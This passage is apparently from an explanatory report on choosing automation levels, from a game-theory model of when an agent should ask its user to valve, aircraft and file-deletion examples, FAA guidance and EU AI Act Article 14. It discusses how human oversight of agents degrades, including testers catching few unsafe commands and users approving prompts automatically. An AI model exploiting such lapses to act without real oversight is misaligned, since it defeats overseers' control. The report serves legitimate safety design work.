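
Having the agent ask and the user oversee is the best combination when *w·P* > *A* + *H*, where *w* is the chance of an unsafe action, *P* is the penalty for one, and *A* + *H* is the combined effort of asking and overseeing. One simulation set the penalty at 50 and each kind of effort at 0.1, so the agent should ask whenever the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.4%.

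Their main theorem covers longer interactions, in which one action affects the next, and does not require the human and the agent to have identical payoffs. Under the theorem, if the agent does at least as well by acting as by asking in a given situation, the human is no worse off when the agent acts. The theorem assumes that the game is a *Markov potential game*, which means that when either player changes its own behaviour, its expected payoff changes by exactly as much as a single score shared by both players. It also makes the *ask-burden assumption*, that the human gains nothing from being asked beyond what the shared score already counts.

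The proof is short:

1. The agent's payoff changes by the same amount as the shared score. If the agent is no worse off when it acts, the score has not fallen.
2. The human's payoff is the shared score plus a part that depends only on the agent's behaviour.
3. By the ask-burden assumption, that second part does not fall when the agent acts instead of asking. The human's total therefore does not fall either.

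The theorem's result follows largely from its assumptions. If both players have the same payoff, whatever is good for the agent is good for the human by definition. The theorem assumes that the agent's incentives match its user's, but building such an agent is the difficult part. Overman and Bayati show that a weaker result holds when the payoffs differ slightly. If the two players' expected payoffs never differ by more than some amount, the human still benefits whenever the agent gains more than twice that amount by acting. The ask-burden assumption may also fail for people who value being asked for its own sake, as some of the airline pilots and Finnish householders seemed to.

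In the table, asking only adds a penalty if the human is trusting, and overseeing only adds a penalty if the agent is acting. Neither the human nor the agent then has a reason to change alone, so the agent may never ask and the human may never oversee, however dangerous the actions are. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe arrangement exists, there is one that uses the least oversight, and that neither player can improve on it alone while staying safe. But they guarantee only that learning leads the players to some stable arrangement, which may not be that one.

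In experiments, two language models, one acting as the agent and the other as the human, found a good arrangement. They practised on 114 office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without saying for how long. On 30 new tasks, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw at almost the same rates.

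The simulated human does not get bored, but a real one may catch only a fraction *c* of the unsafe actions, in which case asking is worthwhile only when *w·c·P* > *A* + *H*. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, which raises the threshold for *w* from 0.4% to about 2.9% with the same penalty and costs as before. The game also treats the cost of asking as fixed, whereas the testers became less likely to catch a dangerous command as they saw more prompts. An agent deciding whether to ask about a harmless edit should therefore consider that asking will leave its user less attentive to the next request.

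## How should a designer choose the level for a given action?

A designer should choose a level for each action, not for the whole machine. The choice depends on how much time the operator has, how often the machine identifies the danger correctly, whether anyone can undo the action, and whether a needless action does more harm than a late one. A plant computer might therefore close one valve automatically but need the operator's permission to close the valve beside it.

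### Objections to choosing a level at all

Some researchers think designers should not work from levels at all. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argued in 2011 that a scale showing who does what hides how much people and machines depend on each other. Suppose a technician is repairing line 12 when the computer detects a leak there. The controller knows about the repair but has not seen the pressure readings, while the computer has the readings but no record of the repair. Level 7 allows the computer to close the valve and then tell the controller. It does not specify how the controller could have entered the repair into the computer, or how the technician would know to stand clear, and these details may matter more than the level.

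In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that a single scale wrongly implies that more automation means less human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a design can be high on both. For example, a surgical robot is highly automated but lets the surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs.

This is a good objection to rating a whole system with one number, but a weaker one for a single action. Either the valve can close without the controller's approval or it can't, and no display can give both the controller and the computer the final say at the same moment. Shneiderman accepts something similar for airbags, anti-lock brakes and implanted defibrillators, which he places in a region of high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene. He asks for them to be designed extremely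 carefully, tested extensively and monitored in use. He is therefore closer to Inagaki on fast emergencies than his framework suggests.

The critics also disagree with each other. Shneiderman rejects the idea that computers can be teammates, which he attributes to later work by Johnson and others. He wants people to think of themselves as operating a device.

Sheridan replies that people have asked too much of the scale. Shneiderman quotes him writing in 2000 that readers had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". *Modeling Human–System Interaction* answers the complaint that the scale does not guide designers by pointing out that the 1978 paper never set out to do so. That is a fair defence of the 1978 paper, but the complaint does apply to some of Sheridan's later work, because the four-function model he published with Parasuraman and Wickens in 2000 was meant to help designers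 decide what to automate and how far.

A more practical objection is that a designer cannot tell from the level how well people will perform. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies, Jamieson and Skraaning write that human-factors models "have shown little utility in predicting performance outcomes".

The level of automation is useful in a limited way because it records what happens if the operator does not respond. A designer has to decide this even without a numbered scale. The designer still has to work out the messages, the training and the means of undoing the action, and then test them with operators.

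### What the published guidance recommends

The National Research Council's 1998 panel on air traffic control recommended high levels of automation for choosing actions in tasks with little uncertainty or risk. In riskier tasks, it said, the computer should only suggest a preferred option, which is level 4. Designers who wanted a higher level for these tasks would have to prevent the loss of vigilance, situation awareness, skills and teamwork, and ensure that people could recover from a failure. The panel also wanted people to carry out the computer's suggestion by hand or by voice, because this would encourage them to review it.

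The rule makes sense for a controller who has several minutes to separate two aircraft. It works less well elsewhere, because "risk" includes both acting wrongly and acting too late, and these call for opposite designs. An automatic emergency braking system could brake for no reason, but it could also brake too late if it had to wait for the driver's approval. If designers applied the panel's limit to cars without using its exception, the car could only warn the driver.

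The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) included the panel's limit in its human-factors standard. The 2003 edition's chapter on the subject, *Automation*, also requires designers to keep the user in command. Yet it allows automation to veto the user's actions with no override, though only when "there is not enough time for the user to make a decision", and cites Inagaki for this rule. The two rules are hard to reconcile, since a user whom the machine can veto is not in command at that moment.

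The 2016 edition still included the limit on risky tasks. Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021), in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*, drafted a replacement chapter that has no equivalent rule. Their draft still requires an override and a backup for critical automation, and recommends letting operators delegate functions to the automation and take them back.

The draft also recommends that a decision aid offer advice if the advice is at least 70% reliable. That threshold may be reasonable for advice, which a person can ignore, but it should not be used for action. In the earlier calculations, acting first became the safer choice when about 14% of alarms were true in one case and 80% in the other, so no single percentage suits every action. Cardosi and colleagues also advise against decision aids when there is too little time to act on a decision, so in a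 very fast emergency a designer may have to choose between automating the action and leaving it out.

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that mixes levels within one task, intended for an operator supervising several uncrewed naval boats. The framework starts from a NASA scale with eight levels, whose numbers do not match Sheridan and Verplank's, and divides each decision into four stages.

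| Stage | What the machine does | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Gathers and filters detections | Call up the detailed data |
| Orient | Suggests what the detections mean, with reasons | Check the unfiltered view |
| Decide | Ranks possible actions, with reasons | Choose one or create another |
| Act | Carries out routine manoeuvres, but seeks approval for critical or escalatory actions | Approve or veto critical actions; override routine ones where physically possible |

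Van Tuijn and colleagues first had two naval experts try separate interfaces for two of the NASA levels, in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level was clearly better throughout, so they combined the two and tested the result with two more experts. Tests with only four experts can show that the design is plausible, but not that it is safe.

The framework's "human-approved execution" mode also shows why designers should check how a mode works rather than rely on its name. In this mode, the machine acts after the operator approves or after a visible countdown expires, so it can take a critical action while the operator is away from the desk. On the ten-step scale this is a veto window, and a navy that wanted a person to agree to every escalation would have to remove the countdown.

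Designers have even less guidance for adaptive automation, which changes level during use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found relatively few guidelines for dividing functions between people and such systems, although it found that the systems generally improved performance.

### A procedure based on four facts

For a given action, a designer can work through the following steps.

1. Find out how long after the alarm the action would still prevent most of the harm. Compare this with the time that slow operators need to understand the alarm and answer it.
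2. Estimate what share of the alarms will be true in service.
3. Find out how much of the harm from a needless action the operator could undo, and how soon the operator would notice the need.
4. Compare the cost of a needless action, after any reversal, with the cost of a late one.

The results point to an arrangement.

| What the designer finds | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Even slow operators have time to judge the proposal, and a needless action would do lasting harm | Ask first |
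| Operators have time, but the action is frequent and easy to undo | Act and report |
| An alert operator has time to object, but waiting for an absent or overloaded one would be dangerous | Veto window |
| Nobody has time to object, and acting first has the lower expected loss | Announce and act |
| Nobody has time to object, and acting first has the higher expected loss | Do not automate the action; look for a better sensor or a milder action |

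The first step must account for slow responses, which an average can hide. The National Research Council's panel warned that median response times can have very different implications from the longest ones. Suppose a leak becomes serious after 40 seconds. Half of the controllers respond within 15 seconds, but one in ten takes more than a minute. Approval then comes too late 10% of the time, but a designer who looks only at the median will see 25 seconds to spare and have the machine ask first. If a late response causes a loss of 100 and a needless closure a loss of 5, acting first has the lower expected loss whenever more than a third of the alarms are true.

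The second step can change the answer too, because designers can often improve the detection. The leak detector described earlier caught 99% of leaks, but only about 9% of its alarms were true. Suppose the computer acts only when two such detectors both detect a leak, and that their errors are independent. It still catches about 98% of leaks, but false alarms fall from one in 100 checks on sound pipes to one in 10,000, so about 91% of its alarms are true. Given the 14% threshold from the earlier example, the computer should ask first if it relies on one detector but can act first if it requires both to agree.

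The weak point in that calculation is its assumption that failures are independent. Two sensors on the same frozen pipe may fail together, and then the second adds little.

Designers can sometimes also change the other two facts. Partly closing a valve may slow a leak with much less disruption than shutting the line, and a backup makes a deletion reversible. Such changes are worth trying before arguing over the level, because a needless action may then do so little harm that the level hardly matters.

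The procedure produces a candidate design that still needs testing. The FAA's 2003 chapter recommends comparing different ways of dividing the work in realistic simulations of the whole system, since an arrangement that suits one task may not suit the rest. Designers should include false alarms and missed dangers in these tests, because a simulation in which the machine is always right will bias the results towards giving it more authority.

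### Closing a valve, diverting an aircraft and deleting a file

The entries below are illustrative. They assume that two sensors agree about the leak and that the valve supplies nothing else.

| | Closing a leaking valve | Diverting an aircraft to another airport | Deleting a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | About 40 seconds | Usually many minutes | Usually no deadline |
| Is the machine right? | Usually | Uncertain, because weather, fuel and the passengers' needs all matter | Depends on what the user meant |
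| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, by reopening the valve | Only partly, because the aircraft has burned fuel | Yes with a backup; otherwise perhaps not |
| Cost of a needless action | A short interruption | Delay, extra fuel and a less familiar airport | Almost nothing, or months of work |
| Cost of a late action | A spreading leak | Little at first, but much more as fuel runs low | Almost nothing |
| Arrangement | Veto window, or announce and act if the leak spreads faster | Ask first | Act and report if recoverable; ask first if permanent |

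If the valve also supplies cooling water to a reactor, there is a stronger case for requiring the controller's approval before the computer closes it, even though the valve, the sensors and the leak are the same. A needless closure could do more harm than the leak, and the controller may have information about the reactor that the computer lacks.

The National Research Council's panel recommended that pilots actively choose to load messages affecting control of the flight into an aircraft's flight computer, rather than having them load automatically. Olson and Sarter's simulator results show that a pilot may still accept a bad instruction. But when the crew has many minutes to decide, they can check the fuel and call the airline, which they could not do during a collision warning.

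Asking the pilots before diverting fails if neither can answer. The aircraft would then continue until something else stopped it, so a designer should treat "divert when nobody in the cockpit responds" as a separate action with its own level. The designer would also need to test how the machine detects that nobody is responding, because a crew busy with another emergency might ignore a prompt.

A better design may avoid the need to choose a level for deleting the file. An agent could move the file to a recoverable folder and delete it permanently after 30 days, giving the user a month to veto the deletion. This would work poorly for a file that the user must erase quickly, such as one containing confidential data stored by mistake.

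### Approving a class of emergencies in advance

Inagaki proposes that operators approve life-saving actions beforehand, which would keep some consent when there is no time to ask. Van Tuijn and colleagues' framework has a practical version of this, in which the crew can set before a mission which kinds of action the machine carries out by itself and which it submits for approval. The crew can also lock critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to automatic during the mission, when time pressure might tempt them to.

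Such approval means little unless the operator can predict what the machine will do. Compare two instructions to the plant computer:

- Take any action necessary to prevent a serious leak.
- If both sensors on line 12 detect a leak while reactor 2 is shut down, close valve 12 and sound the alarm.

A controller who accepts a rule that the machine may act "when necessary" hands over the judgement about what is necessary. If the rule instead states the trigger, the action and the main exception, the controller can see what is missing, such as the technicians' repair schedule, and object.

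Operators should also see the action before they approve it, including a case where it is wrong. F-16 pilots triggered the automatic recovery in training, so they knew what they were accepting. A plant could use a simulator to show controllers the computer stopping a leak and then shutting down an intact line. A form to sign at the start of each shift would be cheaper, but people would probably come to sign it as automatically as users of coding agents approve commands.

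Advance approval has to come from the right person. A plant manager may have good reasons to order automatic closure, but that order is company policy and doesn't mean the controller on duty has consented. Other people, such as the driver behind a car that brakes needlessly, may never have a chance to consent. Advance approval can't justify a risk to them, so the designer still needs evidence that the action prevents more harm than it causes.

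Approval also needs a way to expire, because an operator who agreed to one version of the software has not agreed to whatever the next update does. A needless activation is also a good reason to ask again. Letting operators take back a delegated function, as in Cardosi and colleagues' draft, gives them a way to withdraw approval. But frequent changes carry a risk, since van Tuijn and colleagues warn that configurable modes may leave operators unsure who is in control. It is probably safer to have operators delegate a few well-known classes of emergency than to give them a long list of options.

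In Yan's experiment, people's own rules protected them worst, which is a reason for caution about all of this. Those rules covered broad categories, and the participants had no training. Narrower rules and trained operators might do better, but that needs testing.

### Does the law allow a machine to act first?

Choosing a level does not determine who is responsible for the result. David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University, noted this among the criticisms of the levels, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Two legal texts address part of the problem by specifying what control a person must keep.

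The first is the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, also called the Vienna Convention, which requires drivers to have control of their vehicles at all times. Inagaki wrote in 2011 that warnings were fully compatible with the convention but that a system taking control by its own decision was not.

An amendment that came into force in March 2016 largely removed this difficulty. Systems that influence how a car drives now count as compatible with the driver's duty of control if they meet international vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. The convention therefore permits a car to act first, and even permits hard protection, which the driver cannot override, if the system meets the regulations. A further amendment, in force since July 2022, allows an automated driving system to satisfy the requirement for a driver if it complies with national rules. National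 law still determines who pays when a car brakes unnecessarily.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. In proportion to the risk, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

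Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. A veto window or an act-and-report design could satisfy it, if the overseer can understand what the system is doing and intervene. A system at level 9, which informs people only if it decides to, would be much harder to justify. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

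These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply on two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and parts of critical infrastructure
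- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers

As of October 2026, the only published harmonised standard for high-risk systems covers quality management, so designers have no official technical standard for what counts as adequate oversight, including how long a veto window should last.

Article 14 will also apply to fewer emergency systems than its wording suggests. The Act leaves aircraft and cars mainly to their own safety laws, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group. A coding agent that deletes a file is not usually a high-risk system. The plant computer might be, depending on where it is installed and what it is for. The 2026 regulation limits "safety components" to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which would include a system that closes a valve to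 stop a dangerous leak but not one that adjusts it to save energy. If the computer only follows fixed rules that engineers wrote, it is probably not an AI system under the Act.

Where Article 14 does apply, it will be hardest to satisfy for actions that finish before anyone can react. An overseer can switch off a system that has wrongly closed a valve, but cannot interrupt a closure that takes half a second. People have to oversee such an action beforehand, by testing the system and deciding which emergencies it may handle, and afterwards, by reviewing what it did.
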